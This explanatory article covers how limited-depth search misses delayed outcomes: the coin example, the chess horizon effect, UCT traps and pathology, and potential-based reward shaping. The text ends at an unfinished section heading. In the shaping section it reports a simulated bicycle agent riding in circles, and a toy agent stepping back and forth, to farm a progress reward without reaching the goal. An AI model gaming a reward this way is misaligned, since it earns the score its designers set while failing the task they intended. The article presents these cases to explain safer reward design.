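# Delayed Reward and Limited Lookahead: How Learned Rewards and Values Let a Search See Distant Bad Outcomes

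## Why a search of limited depth misses delayed outcomes

Lookahead search means choosing an action by simulating what would follow from each available action and comparing the results. Programs that play chess and Go use it, as do many agents that plan in video games. The number of possible futures grows so fast with their length that nearly every search stops after a limited number of steps, and later outcomes don't affect the comparison. An agent that plans this way can therefore choose a small immediate gain that leads to a disaster after the last step it simulated.

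In the arcade game Q*Bert, for example, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes and can hop off the edge. The fall takes many time steps, and the player loses a life only at the end of it. The score stays the same during the fall, so a search that adds up changes in score and stops before the fall ends has no basis for preferring a safe hop.

*Deep Learning for Reward Design to Improve Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Guo, Singh and colleagues, 2016) points out that a search could in principle take this fall into account, given enough depth and enough simulated trajectories. The depth and number of trajectories needed depend on how far off the disaster is and, less obviously, on how the rewards reflect it.

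### States, rewards and returns

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. At each time step, the agent is in a state, which describes everything about its situation that matters for what comes next, such as the positions of all the pieces on a board. The agent takes an action, receives a numerical reward, and moves to a next state that may depend partly on chance. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state.

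A good policy maximises the return, which is the sum of the rewards along the whole sequence of steps. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, give later rewards less weight. With the steps numbered from 0, the return is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ^2 r₂ + γ^3 r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward's weight once for each step of delay. At γ = 0.99, a reward 20 steps away keeps 82% of its weight, and a reward 100 steps away keeps 37%. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. Discounting also keeps the sum of rewards finite in tasks that never end. A reward of 1 at every step has a return of 1/(1 − γ), or 100 when γ is 0.99. A reward of 0.1 at every step then has a return of 10, which the example below uses.

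### How a tree search picks an action

To look ahead, a search needs a model that predicts the next state and reward. The model may be an exact simulator, such as the rules of chess or a copy of a video game, or a predictor learned from experience. *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes* (Kearns, Mansour and Ng, 2001) needs only a model that takes any state and action and returns a reward and one sampled next state. Being able to choose any state makes planning possible, because the planner can try an action, go back and try another, which an agent acting in the world can seldom do.

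From the current state the search branches once for each action, then branches again from each resulting state, down to a lookahead depth of H steps. Efroni, Dalal and colleagues (2019), in *How to Combine Tree-Search Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, score a path through this tree as

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(H−1) r_(H−1) + γ^H v(s_H)

The last term is the leaf evaluation, in which a value function v estimates the expected return from s_H, the state where the search stops, onward. Many searches omit this term, which amounts to assuming that nothing good or bad happens after step H. The search works back from the ends of the tree, keeping the total of the best action at each state, until every action at the root has a total. The agent takes the action with the highest total, then searches again from the next state.

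A full tree soon becomes too large to build. UCT (upper confidence bounds applied to trees), which Kocsis and Szepesvári introduced in 2006 in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, is widely used to avoid this problem. It samples trajectories one at a time, each starting from the current state and running until the task ends or the depth limit is reached. UCT is a form of Monte Carlo tree search, and Sutton and Barto describe the basic cycle of such a search in four steps. The program selects actions inside the stored tree until it reaches the edge, adds a new state there, and continues from that state using a rule that takes little compute, often choosing actions at random. It then adds up the trajectory's discounted rewards and uses the total to update the average return of each action it took inside the tree.

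What distinguishes UCT is how it selects. In state s at depth d it picks the action a with the largest value of

Q(s, a, d) + 2C_p √( ln N(s, d) / N(s, a, d) )

Q is the average return of the earlier trajectories that took action a in state s at depth d, counted from that point on. N(s, d) is the number of visits to s at depth d, N(s, a, d) is the number of those visits on which the program took action a, and C_p is a constant. The second term is large for actions with few trials. Suppose that one action has an average of 0.5 after 60 trials and another has 0.4 after 10. If 2C_p is 1, their scores are 0.77 and 1.05, and the next trajectory takes the second action. If 2C_p is 0.1, the scores are 0.53 and 0.47, and it takes the first. After the last trajectory, the agent takes the root action with the highest Q, ignoring the second term.

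Kocsis and Szepesvári note that sampling selectively, so that half the actions are left out at every level of a tree of depth D, divides the work by 2^D. They also proved that, for a task with a fixed number of steps, UCT's probability of choosing a wrong action at the root falls to zero as the number of trajectories grows. That guarantee applies to the task as cut off at the depth limit. If the best action over H steps differs from the best action over the whole future, more trajectories make UCT more likely to choose the action that is best over only H steps.

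### A coin now or an income for ever

Suppose an agent receives a reward of 0.1 at every step and makes one choice, at step 0. If it takes action A, it collects a coin worth an extra 1 but dies at step 20, so it receives the 0.1 only at steps 0 to 19. If it takes action B, it leaves the coin and receives 0.1 at every step forever. The discount factor γ is 0.99.

Over the whole future, B returns 10, while A returns the coin plus twenty payments, 1 + 10(1 − γ^20), or about 2.82. B is better by 10γ^20 − 1, or about 7.2, which is the value of all the income from step 20 onward minus the coin.

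A search without leaf evaluation counts only the rewards from step 0 to step H − 1. For any H up to 20, both actions bring the same income in those steps, so A leads by exactly the value of the coin. For a larger H, the search also counts the payments that A forfeits between step 20 and step H − 1, so B's lead becomes 10(γ^20 − γ^H) − 1, which stays negative until H reaches 33. The table gives the totals and the number of action sequences of each length for an agent with four actions at every step.

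| Steps counted (H) | Total for A | Total for B | Total for A with a penalty of 2 at death | Sequences with four actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.956 | 0.956 | 1.956 | 1.0 × 10^6 |
| 20 | 2.821 | 1.821 | 2.821 | 1.1 × 10^12 |
| 21 | 2.821 | 1.903 | 1.185 | 4.4 × 10^12 |
| 32 | 2.821 | 2.750 | 1.185 | 1.8 × 10^19 |
| 33 | 2.821 | 2.823 | 1.185 | 7.4 × 10^19 |
| No limit | 2.821 | 10.000 | 1.185 | – |

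The death happens at step 20, so the search includes it from H = 21 onward. Yet at every depth from 21 to 32, the search still picks A, even though its model and arithmetic are correct. Dying carries no immediate penalty; the agent only loses the rewards it would have received afterwards. At H = 21, the search has counted just one missing reward of 0.1, against a coin worth 1.

A search of limited depth can miss a bad outcome in two ways. The outcome may occur beyond the search depth, a problem known in chess programming as the horizon effect. Or the outcome may occur within the search depth, but the reward lost because of it would have been earned only beyond that depth. A designer who checks only whether the simulations reach the bad outcome will miss the second case.

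Discounting explains little of this. Without it, B would still need 31 steps to pull ahead in the rewards the search counts. The coin's value matters much more. If the coin were worth 2, the necessary depth would rise from 33 to 48, even though the death would come no later and B would still be better by more than 6.

Searching again at every step does not help either. By step 1 the agent has taken the coin and is in a dead end, a state from which the bad outcome will follow whatever it does. A later search may well find the death, but by then no action can prevent it.

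Suppose that dying carries a reward of −2. At H = 21, the penalty has a weight of γ^20 and lowers A's total by about 1.64, so B wins by 0.72. (Any penalty above about 1.12 would make B win.) At H = 20, the penalty is one step beyond the search's limit, so A still wins by the full value of the coin. A penalty at the moment of death therefore fixes the second kind of hiding but not the first.

Whether a task has an immediate penalty for failure often depends on an arbitrary choice in how somebody wrote its rewards. Sutton and Barto give two reward schemes for an agent that must keep a pole upright on a moving cart. One gives +1 for every step without a failure, and the other gives −1 on each failure and 0 otherwise. Over an unlimited future, balancing the pole is the best policy under either scheme, but a short search can evaluate a fall very differently under each. Under the first scheme,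 with a discount factor γ of 0.99, a fall forfeits up to 100 points of future reward, but a search that stops one step after the fall counts only one or two points of that loss. Under the second, the search counts the −1 penalty as soon as the pole falls.

Video games often resemble the first scheme. In Guo and colleagues' Atari planner, the reward was the change in score, and a simulated trajectory ended when the player lost a life. In a game that deducts no points for dying, death therefore lowered a trajectory's total reward only by preventing the player from scoring more points.

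### What more depth costs

Extending the search to 33 or 48 steps takes far more computation. With k actions at each step, there are k^H sequences of length H, and the last column of the table shows the result for four actions. A computer that checked a billion sequences a second would finish the 21-step search in about 73 minutes, but the 33-step search would take more than 2,300 years. The twelve extra steps, needed only so that enough missing income adds up, multiply the work by nearly 17 million.

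These figures are for the crudest possible search. Many sequences lead to the same state, and a program that merges duplicates does far less work. Kearns and colleagues observe that if only N₀ states are reachable, no level of the tree needs more than N₀ nodes. The coin problem has few distinct states because nothing the agent does after the first choice makes any difference. The savings are much smaller in large games. When Kocsis and Szepesvári tested UCT on artificial two-player game trees with B moves per position and a depth of D, the number of trajectories it needed to find the correct move grew roughly as B^(D/2). Halving the exponent saves a great deal of work, but if the same rate held for a four-action problem at depth 33, a single decision would still take about nine billion trajectories.

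The tree grows even faster when outcomes are random, because each action can lead to many next states. The algorithm of Kearns and colleagues draws C samples for every action, so its tree grows as (kC)^H. The amount of computation does not depend on the number of states, which may be infinite, but the required depth depends on γ and on the accuracy wanted. If no reward exceeds 1 and γ is 0.99, the discounted rewards beyond step H can add up to as much as 100γ^H, and the search must go 459 steps deep to bring that below the value of one coin. The coin example needs only 33 steps because its income is small and steady, and that can't be assumed for an unknown task.

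Kearns and colleagues also proved that no planner that can only query the simulator can avoid exponential growth in general. Their proof uses a tree with two actions at each state and a reward at a single leaf, chosen at random. Every other reward is zero, so the rewards along the way don't indicate where that leaf is, and finding it takes on the order of 2^H queries. The proof doesn't cover a planner with outside knowledge, such as an estimate of how good the states at the edge of the tree are. The same paper suggests using such estimates at the leaves in place of zeros.

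A deeper search and more accurate leaf estimates can partly substitute for each other. The analysis by Efroni and colleagues implies that a search of depth H multiplies the effect of a value-function error at the root by γ^H, where γ is the discount factor. When γ is 0.99, 72% of the worst-case error remains after 33 steps. Greater depth still usually helps. Sutton and Barto cite the backgammon program TD-Gammon, which combined a learned value function with a search of a few steps. It made better moves when it searched deeper, but took longer over each one.

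### Reaching an outcome and assigning the blame

A search of limited depth misses a delayed outcome when its simulated steps do not reach the consequence, or do not reach enough of it. A learning agent has a different difficulty with delayed outcomes, called the temporal credit assignment problem. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) traces this problem to Marvin Minsky in 1961 and describes it as learning to associate actions with distant outcomes. Chess is the usual example, and *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026), a paper on groups of learning agents, also uses it. The reward comes only at the end of the game, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and the last move is hardly ever the sole reason for the result.

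The coin example separates the difficulty of reaching a delayed consequence from that of identifying its cause. Suppose the agent has no model and takes action A. It reaches the consequence when it dies, but it doesn't know that, of its twenty actions, only the one at step 0 was to blame. Many learning methods treat closeness in time as a sign of responsibility, as Pignatelli and colleagues point out, and such a method would begin by blaming the action at step 19. A search that counts 33 steps avoids this problem because it simulates A and B separately from the same state and compares their totals.

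Finding a successful run does not ensure that an agent can learn from it, and being able to learn from success does not ensure that the agent will find it. In a task where the agent must pick up a key and much later open a door, there is no credit to assign until a run succeeds. Pignatelli and colleagues treat the two problems separately and cite several studies in which common algorithms learned little from a few isolated successes.

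The distinction matters because most attempts to help a short search rely partly on learning. Designers have three options. They can search more steps ahead, until the simulated steps include both the bad outcome and enough of the loss that follows. They can use a learned value function to evaluate the leaves. This function is most often trained by temporal-difference learning, which adjusts the value of each state towards the reward and the value that come next. Or they can change the reward, so that the search adds up an internal reward containing a bonus or penalty while the designer still judges the agent by the objective reward, such as the game score.

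In the coin example, a one-step search would choose B if the leaves had correct values, or if action A carried a penalty of slightly more than 1. A learner that gets either one from experience must already have traced the death back to the coin. Changing the reward is also risky. Sutton and Barto warn that a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces might learn to capture them and lose the game. Potential-based shaping removes this danger for an agent that maximises the full return, because it only adds rewards in a way that leaves the best policy unchanged.

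## Chess programs and traps beyond the search depth

In the coin example, the search assigned no value to anything after its last step. Chess programs need a leaf evaluation, because the only reward comes at the end of the game and a search of a few moves rarely gets that far. For decades this evaluation was mostly a count of the pieces on each side, with smaller terms for factors such as king safety. Programs that used it still lost games through avoidable mistakes. Berliner (1973), in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program*, named this fault the horizon effect and attributed it to an interaction between the evaluation and the rule that ends the search.

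A chess search also has to account for the opponent's moves. Minimax search does this by working back from the evaluated positions, taking the highest value on the program's turns and the lowest on the opponent's. Chess programmers count depth in plies, where a ply is one move by one side.

### A doomed bishop

Hans Berliner, a former world correspondence chess champion, gave a typical example in his doctoral thesis, *Chess as Problem Solving* (1974). A program playing White searches three plies. Black is attacking White's bishop, which can't escape. If it retreats to b3, a black pawn advances to c4 and traps it. The program searches bishop to b3, pawn to c4, and any White move, then checks for captures and correctly finds that White loses the bishop.

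The program keeps searching and finds a line that seems better. White pushes a pawn to e5, attacking a knight. If Black takes the bishop now, White takes the knight, so Black does better to take the pawn. White then retreats the bishop to b3. That is the third and last ply of the search, so the program does not see Black's next move, pawn to c4. The bishop is still on the board and nothing can capture it immediately, so White seems to have lost only a pawn.

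On the next turn the threat is within the search depth again, and the program looks for another way to delay it. Friedel (2020), in *Darkness on the Horizon (1)*, retells the example in modern notation and adds a continuation in which White's rook captures a bishop on d7, a knight recaptures, and White again retreats to b3 on the last ply. In the table, a pawn counts as 1, a bishop or knight as 3 and a rook as 5.

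| What White does | Balance the search expects | Balance once the bishop falls |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the loss | −3 | −3 |
| Gives up a pawn first | −1 | −4 |
| Gives up the pawn, then a rook for a bishop | −3 | −6 |

The figures leave out a pawn that White can take just before losing the bishop. By delaying twice, White loses three points, as much as the bishop is worth, and still loses the bishop. Berliner had seen programs keep delaying like this for five or six moves in a row, turning a comfortable lead into a hopeless position.

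In the coin example, the search only lacked information about the future. A chess program's search also compares thousands of final positions and picks the line that looks best, so it tends to pick lines whose final positions it overrates. Any delay that pushes the loss of a threatened piece beyond the search depth makes a line look better, as long as the delay gives up less material than the piece is worth.

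A deeper search still has a limit, so it can make the same mistake. *Computer Chess and Search* (Marsland, 1991) gives a position in which even an eight-ply search might put four pawns, one after another, in the path of an attacking bishop to protect a queen that is lost anyway. Friedel describes a position that Black wins easily by letting a rook be captured. Many programs of the early 1980s would instead give up four pawns to delay the capture and end up with a draw.

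Berliner also described a positive horizon effect, in which a program takes a gain too early. In one of his positions, White has a pawn close to promotion, and two quiet bishop moves would ensure that it becomes a queen. A program searching three plies ahead pushes the pawn at once because that wins a knight within its search depth. White must then force checkmate with a bishop and a knight, which is difficult.

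### Lengthening the dangerous lines

The usual first defence is quiescence search, which postpones the evaluation until the position has calmed down. When the main search reaches its depth limit, the program does the following:

1. It evaluates the position as it stands. The side to move may settle for this value, since it doesn't have to capture anything.
2. It tries each available capture, and in some programs also checks.
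3. From each resulting position, it repeats the first two steps for the other side.
4. It ends a line when neither side wants to capture any more, and passes the values back by minimax.

Suppose the main search ends with a queen taking a defended rook. Counting material at that point gives the program a gain of 5 points. Quiescence search also considers the recapture of the queen, worth 9, which turns the gain into a loss of 4.

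The protection covers only the kinds of moves that the quiescence search includes. The program in Berliner's example had such a search, but it didn't see that the bishop would be trapped because the trapping move, pawn to c4, captures nothing. Richard Greenblatt's program of the 1960s also searched each new best line two plies further to see whether the advantage survived. This would expose the pawn sacrifice in the example, but Berliner pointed out that it works only against threats that take a single move to carry out.

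Berliner's solution was to apply the same rules throughout the search, so that there was no boundary beyond which a loss could go unnoticed. His program CAPS-II considered only 1.5 to 3 moves per position on average and regularly searched ten plies deep, when the best programs searched five. It solved many deep tactical problems but played complete games poorly.

Other programmers kept a full search to a fixed depth and extended selected lines, most often those with a check, which the opponent must answer. Robert Hyatt, who co-wrote the champion program Cray Blitz, explains in the forum post *Re: What is horizon effect?* (2006) that a player whose queen is trapped can keep giving check until the search runs out of depth, so that the queen seems safe. The remedy he describes is to add a ply for each check, so that the delaying moves don't use up the depth needed to find the loss.

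Extensions can make a search endless if every extended line qualifies for another extension. *Which nodes to search?* (1997), David Eppstein's lecture notes from UC Irvine, describes a safeguard in which the program counts depth in twenty-fourths of a ply and never extends by a full 24 units, so every move still uses up some depth. The notes also describe singular extensions, which Deep Blue or its predecessors used to search a move further if it was much better than all the others.

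Much of the basic depth comes from alpha-beta pruning, which leaves the minimax result unchanged. Suppose that the program has found that move A guarantees a value of 5. It turns to move B and finds a reply that holds B to 3. B can now be worth 3 at most, so the program skips all the other replies to it. The saving is largest when the program tries the best moves first. With W moves in every position and a depth of D plies, full minimax evaluates W^D final positions. Alpha-beta with perfect ordering evaluates

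W^⌈D/2⌉ + W^⌊D/2⌋ − 1

where the brackets round D/2 up and down. Chess has about 35 moves per position. At six plies the count falls from 1.8 billion to 85,749, and the effort of a plain six-ply search pays for about eleven plies. To get close to this ideal, programs search one ply deep, then two, then three, and use the best moves from each round to order the next. According to Marsland, early experimenters were surprised that this often took less time than searching to the full depth straight away.

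Current chess engines combine deep search with a learned evaluation. Stockfish 18, released in January 2026, can search more than 500 million positions a second on the best hardware, and a neural network evaluates the positions it reaches. The network's training data include more than 100 billion positions evaluated by another engine, Leela Chess Zero. The network also receives direct information about which pieces are under threat, which a plain piece count lacks. The engine adjusts its evaluations using patterns found during the search. Stockfish 19, which has a new network, gained up to 44 rating points over version 18. Learned evaluations can still fail. In Go, for example, the program KataGo fails to evaluate some encircled groups as lost.

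The old blunders are now hard to reproduce. When Friedel republished his article in 2020, he wanted readers to experience the rook position as it was in 1983, but the engine on his web page won it even when it had only a thousandth of a second per move.

Programmers have disagreed about how much of this progress came from depth alone. Marsland cites the 1980 world championship for programs, where Belle, a machine with special chess hardware, convincingly beat Chaos, one of the last programs to search only selected moves. He took this as perhaps the best evidence that deeper search more than makes up for a lack of knowledge. In a 1998 post reproduced in Chess Programming Wiki's *Horizon Effect*, the programmer Amir Ban argued that horizon effects usually limit a program's strength more than its search depth does, and that searching deeper everywhere is a poor way to reduce them.

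Ban's view fits the remedies better. Extending a line of forcing moves takes little computation because each move has few sensible replies, and a program can recognise a check or a capture from the move itself. In Q*Bert, a hop off the pyramid has no similar feature that a program could use to pick it out for deeper search.

### Losses that sampling misses

UCT also follows some lines further than others, but it chooses them by their average results so far. In *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning*, Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2010) asked why UCT had worked so well in Go and so badly in chess, and they attributed the difference partly to what they call shallow traps.

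A player is at risk if some available move would give the opponent a forced win, meaning one that works against every defence. The position after that move is a level-k trap, where k is the length of the opponent's winning line in plies. In a level-3 trap, the opponent moves, the player makes any reply, and the opponent wins. A minimax search of k + 1 plies will always find the trap.

Ramanujan and colleagues looked at 200 grandmaster games after 47 plies and found a trap of level 5 or lower in about 12% of the positions. In 200 artificial games, where a third of the moves were random and a chess program's evaluation guided the rest, the share was as high as 15%. These figures count positions in which one bad move would have lost quickly, whether or not anybody played it. Such traps are very unlikely in Go, where the result depends on territory across the whole board and one line of play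 seldom ends dozens of moves before another.

The researchers then let UCT examine as many positions as minimax needed to find each trap. Their scale runs from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, so the trap move should score close to −1.

| Level of the trap | UCT's value for the move it rated best | UCT's value for the trap move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.083 | −0.250 |
| 3 | 0.020 | −0.012 |
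| 5 | −0.056 | −0.066 |
| 7 | 0.011 | 0.004 |

Each row comes from a single board, which is weak evidence, but a harder test gave a similar result. The researchers started UCT inside the trap and allowed it ten times as many positions as minimax. The value of the level-3 trap soon fell to −1. At levels 5 and 7 it stayed above −0.15, except in some runs that found the level-7 win. The search was deep enough to reach these traps. In the level-7 trap, UCT spent nearly 95% of its time on positions more than seven plies down, some as deep as twenty.

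Averaging can hide the loss. Suppose the opponent has 30 replies to the trap move. One wins by force, and each of the other 29 leaves the player slightly ahead, at 0.1. Minimax values the trap move at −1 because the opponent will choose the winning reply, but the average over all 30 replies is about +0.06.

UCT is supposed to correct this by sampling the opponent's best reply more and more often, but it can do so only once its samples indicate that the reply is good. In a level-5 trap, the reply wins only if the opponent also plays the right second and third moves. With 30 choices at each move, about one random continuation in 900 contains both. Until UCT samples one, it can't distinguish the winning reply from the others.

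Even after the discovery, the old samples still count. Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2010), in *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods*, calculated what this costs. If a position has an average value of v after n visits and every later visit returns a win, the average reaches a target τ after another

n(τ − v)/(1 − τ)

visits. From an average of 0 after 10,000 visits, reaching 0.7 takes more than 23,000 wins in a row. The same arithmetic holds for losses.

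Sampling adds a third way of missing a bad outcome to the two in the coin example. The simulated steps reach the loss, and the loss carries its full penalty, but it has little effect on the average because most of the other results are harmless.

When the same researchers replaced UCT's random playouts with GNU Chess's evaluation of leaf positions, the improved version scored 96.5% with 1,000 iterations against ordinary UCT with 10,000. Yet even with 50,000 iterations, it was only about as strong as a two-ply minimax search using the same evaluation. A two-ply search itself misses a good deal. In 52% of 50 grandmaster games, its value for the best move differed significantly from that of an eight-ply search in at least one position.

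When neither search used chess knowledge, the ranking was reversed, and ordinary UCT scored 94% against a four-ply minimax search that valued each unfinished position by a single random playout. Sampling is therefore a strong method when there is no usable evaluation. It can also produce excellent chess when learned networks suggest moves and evaluate positions, as in AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero.

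### How long UCT can take to recover

Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that UCT eventually finds the best action. In *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (2007), Coquelin and Munos showed that this can take extremely long, even without an opponent. In their example, an agent can stop or go on at each of D steps. If D is 10, stopping at the first step gives a reward of 0.9, and the reward for stopping falls by 0.1 with each later step, reaching 0 at the last. Going on all ten times gives a reward of 1.

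Until UCT first reaches the end, every trajectory that continues earns less than stopping immediately would have. Continuing therefore has a low average reward, and UCT seldom tries it. The same thing happens at each later step. The number of trajectories UCT needs before it first reaches the reward of 1 is at least an exponential of an exponential, and so on, with the number of nested exponentials growing roughly in proportion to D.

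Coquelin and Munos also considered a variant with a larger exploration bonus. Orseau and Munos (2024), in *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*, corrected an oversight in the original proofs and showed that this variant needs at least 2^(2^m) trajectories, where m is D − 2 − 4 log₂ D, rounded down. At depth 32, that is 2^1024, which has 309 digits. A binary tree of that depth has only about 4.3 billion paths. (Their own example, 10^100 trajectories at depth 25, appears to use natural logarithms by mistake.) They also derived a similar bound for the selection rule of AlphaGo and AlphaZero, assuming that the network gives both actions equal weight.

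UCT estimates an action's value from the average result below it. Those results depend on later choices that the search is still improving, but UCT's formula sets its margin of error as if they came from a fixed distribution. The action's true value can therefore lie far above the formula's upper limit. Coquelin and Munos proposed a safer rule with a bonus that grows exponentially with the remaining depth. Near the root, however, this rule samples both actions almost equally for a time exponential in the tree's depth D, even when one branch is plainly better.

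The rewards in this example are arranged to mislead, and Orseau and Munos note that a program could avoid the bound by never revisiting a finished line. Still, a chess trap has much the same structure from the opponent's side, since the win lies at the end of a narrow line whose first moves look ordinary.

### When more search makes the choice worse

More exploration is the obvious fix for a search that gives up on good lines too early, but it can also do harm. In the 1980s, researchers found artificial games in which deeper minimax searches chose worse moves, an effect called lookahead pathology. Nguyen and Ramanujan (2024), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, found it in UCT as well.

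The experiments used two-player games 50 plies deep in which every position is a win for one side or the other. When the winning side is to move, one move always keeps the win, and each of the others loses it with a fixed probability, called the critical rate. For each setting, UCT was run on 500 generated games with budgets from 10 to 100,000 iterations. At a critical rate of 1, where every wrong move loses, larger budgets led to worse decisions whatever the other settings were. At 0.9 this happened mainly with many moves per position and heavy exploration, and at 0.5 it almost disappeared.

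The model was exact throughout, and the two researchers proved that at a critical rate of 1 even perfect evaluations don't help if UCT explores heavily enough. Heavy exploration spreads the samples evenly, so a larger tree averages over ever deeper positions, where the right and wrong moves look almost the same. If each position has two moves, for example, the player is winning in all the positions two plies below the root that follow the right move, and in half of those that follow the wrong one. At four plies the shares are 75% and 62.5%, and at six they are about 69% and 66%. Minimax with perfect evaluations would choose correctly at any depth, because it doesn't average. With imperfect evaluations modelled on Stockfish's, minimax also had trouble, particularly at critical rates of 0.7 and above.

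Real chess has many unforgiving positions. Nguyen and Ramanujan estimated critical rates for large samples of them, using deep Stockfish searches to judge who was winning, and found that 40% to 50% had a rate above 0.9. They did not show that UCT gets worse with more search in chess, and deeper minimax search has clearly helped there. Earlier work found pathology mainly in games where neighbouring positions have unrelated values, which is less true of chess than of the artificial games. Nguyen and Ramanujan advise users to plot the quality of UCT's decisions against the amount of search in their own domain before relying on it.

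## A simulated bicycle and the rule for safe shaping rewards

Reward shaping means adding rewards for steps that lead towards a good outcome or away from a bad one. It can help agents that learn with or without search. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) tried it on a simulated bicycle, and at first their agent learned to ride in circles.

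### Progress paid, retreat free

The two researchers, from the Niels Bohr Institute in Copenhagen, first had the agent learn only to balance. At every time step it received the angle and angular velocity of the handlebars, and the angle, velocity and acceleration of the bicycle's tilt. It then chose how hard to turn the handlebars and how far to lean. *Learning Macro-Actions in Reinforcement Learning*, Randløv's follow-up paper on the same bicycle, gives nine combinations of these actions, a discount factor of 0.99, and a reward of −1 for a fall and 0 at all other times.

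The mistake that causes a fall comes before it, so the agent faces a credit assignment problem: it must work out which earlier choices to blame. The learning method that Randløv (1998) describes in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?") kept a trace for each action in each state. A trace rises when the agent takes that action in that state, then decays, typically by half in about 35 time steps. The method divides the blame for a fall in proportion to the traces, so a choice made 100 steps before the fall gets about 14% as much blame as the last one.

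In the first 151 attempts of one run, the longest ride was 7 metres. Later the agent could ride 30 to 40 metres. Training ended when it kept its balance for 1,000 seconds, or about 2.8 kilometres, which took about 500 falls on average. *It Takes Two Neurons To Ride a Bicycle* (Cook, 2004) gives a higher figure of 1,700 practice rides for an earlier reinforcement learner, which still could not ride in a straight line.

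The agent then had to ride to a goal as well as balance. Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) quotes their report that the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

Suppose, for illustration, that the reward was 1 for every metre the bicycle moved closer to a distant goal, with no penalty for moving away. On a circle with a radius of 20 metres, the bicycle gets 40 metres closer during one half of the lap and moves the same distance away during the other half. Each lap therefore earns a reward of 40, and the agent can ride as many laps as it likes. Riding straight to the goal earns reward faster, but the reward stops when the bicycle arrives.

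In these lecture slides, Klassen illustrates the fault with a few states. Every step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and a step in the right direction gives a bonus of 3. A step forward followed by a step back therefore gives a total reward of 1. Without discounting, an agent collects more reward by repeating those two steps forever than by reaching the goal.

### Why a potential leaves the best policy alone

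Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a way to add rewards without this risk. The designer chooses a potential function Φ, which assigns a number to every state, usually a higher one to a more promising state. For a move from state s to state s′, the shaping reward is

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The theorem is that a policy is optimal with these extra rewards if and only if it is optimal without them. This holds even if the potential is badly wrong about which states are promising.

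To prove this, take any path through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. Over the first N steps, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γ^(N−1)[γΦ(s_N) − Φ(s_(N−1))]

The first bracket contributes γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), so these terms cancel. The same happens between each bracket and the next, which leaves

γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The first term shrinks to zero as N grows if γ is less than 1, the potential is bounded, and the path never ends. The shaped return is therefore the original return minus Φ(s₀). The agent can't choose its starting state, so shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount and preserves their ranking. This holds even when outcomes are random, because the deduction is the same on every path. Klassen adds that nearly optimal policies stay nearly optimal, since the gaps between policies don't change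 either.

A loop of three states, A, B and C, shows what happens to the circling bicycle. Let their potentials be 0, 3 and 6.

| Move | Bonus of 3 for progress only, γ = 1 | Potential-based, γ = 1 | Potential-based, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 3 | 3 | 2.97 |
| B to C | 3 | 3 | 2.94 |
| C back to A | 0 | −6 | −6 |
| Discounted total for the lap | 6 | 0 | 0 |

Under the potential-based scheme, the agent receives the penalty for the whole retreat in one step. With discounting, the shaping rewards for a lap that starts at B add up to −0.09, because the potential of 3 at B is discounted by 3% over three steps. This doesn't put the loop at a disadvantage, because over an unlimited future the discounted shaping rewards from B add up to −3 whatever the agent does.

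Ng and colleagues also proved that any shaping reward without this form makes a worse policy look best in some task. A designer who wants a guarantee without knowing how the task works therefore needs this form, but other shaping rewards can be harmless in a particular task. The penalty for dying in the coin example doesn't have this form, because it lowered the return of only one action, whereas a potential would have changed both returns equally. The penalty did no harm because that action, taking the coin, was already the worse choice.

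### Agents that fall short of the best policy

The theorem compares complete returns and the policies that maximise them. It doesn't guarantee anything about an agent that searches only a few steps ahead or hasn't finished learning. Such an agent may act quite differently with shaping than without it, which is why people use shaping.

When a search stops after H steps, the term γ^H Φ(s_H) has not shrunk to zero, so it affects the choice exactly as a leaf evaluation would. The potential can therefore steer a short search away from a disaster beyond its depth, or into it if the potential is bad.

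Wiewiora (2003) showed in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that shaping a learner's rewards with a potential is equivalent to choosing its starting values. The proof concerns Q-learning, a form of temporal-difference learning that keeps an estimate Q(s, a) for every action a in every state s. After each step, Q-learning moves the estimate for the action just taken a fraction of the way toward the reward plus γ times the best estimate for the next state.

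Two learners go through the same experiences. One starts with all its estimates at zero and receives shaping rewards. The other receives no shaping rewards but starts with Q(s, a) = Φ(s) for every action. Suppose they move from a state with potential 2 to one with potential 4, γ is 0.9, and the task itself gives no reward. The first learner receives a shaping reward of 0.9 × 4 − 2 = 1.6, and since its estimates are zero, its correction is based on 1.6. The second learner's estimate for the first state is 2, and its discounted estimate for the next state is 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, so its correction is also based on a difference of 1.6.

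Wiewiora proved by induction that the corrections always stay equal, so the two learners' estimates differ by the same amount, Φ(s), for every action in a state s. The common rules for choosing an action depend only on the differences between the actions' estimates, so both learners behave the same way.

A bad potential can therefore do as much harm as bad starting values. Wiewiora cites earlier work showing that a learner searching for a goal may need time exponential in the number of states and actions to reach it even once if the starting values are too low. If they are too high and the task involves no chance, the time is only polynomial. So a designer who gives a very low potential to every state near a cliff may delay the discovery of a goal beyond it, even though the best policy still leads there.

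### When the episode ends with a fall

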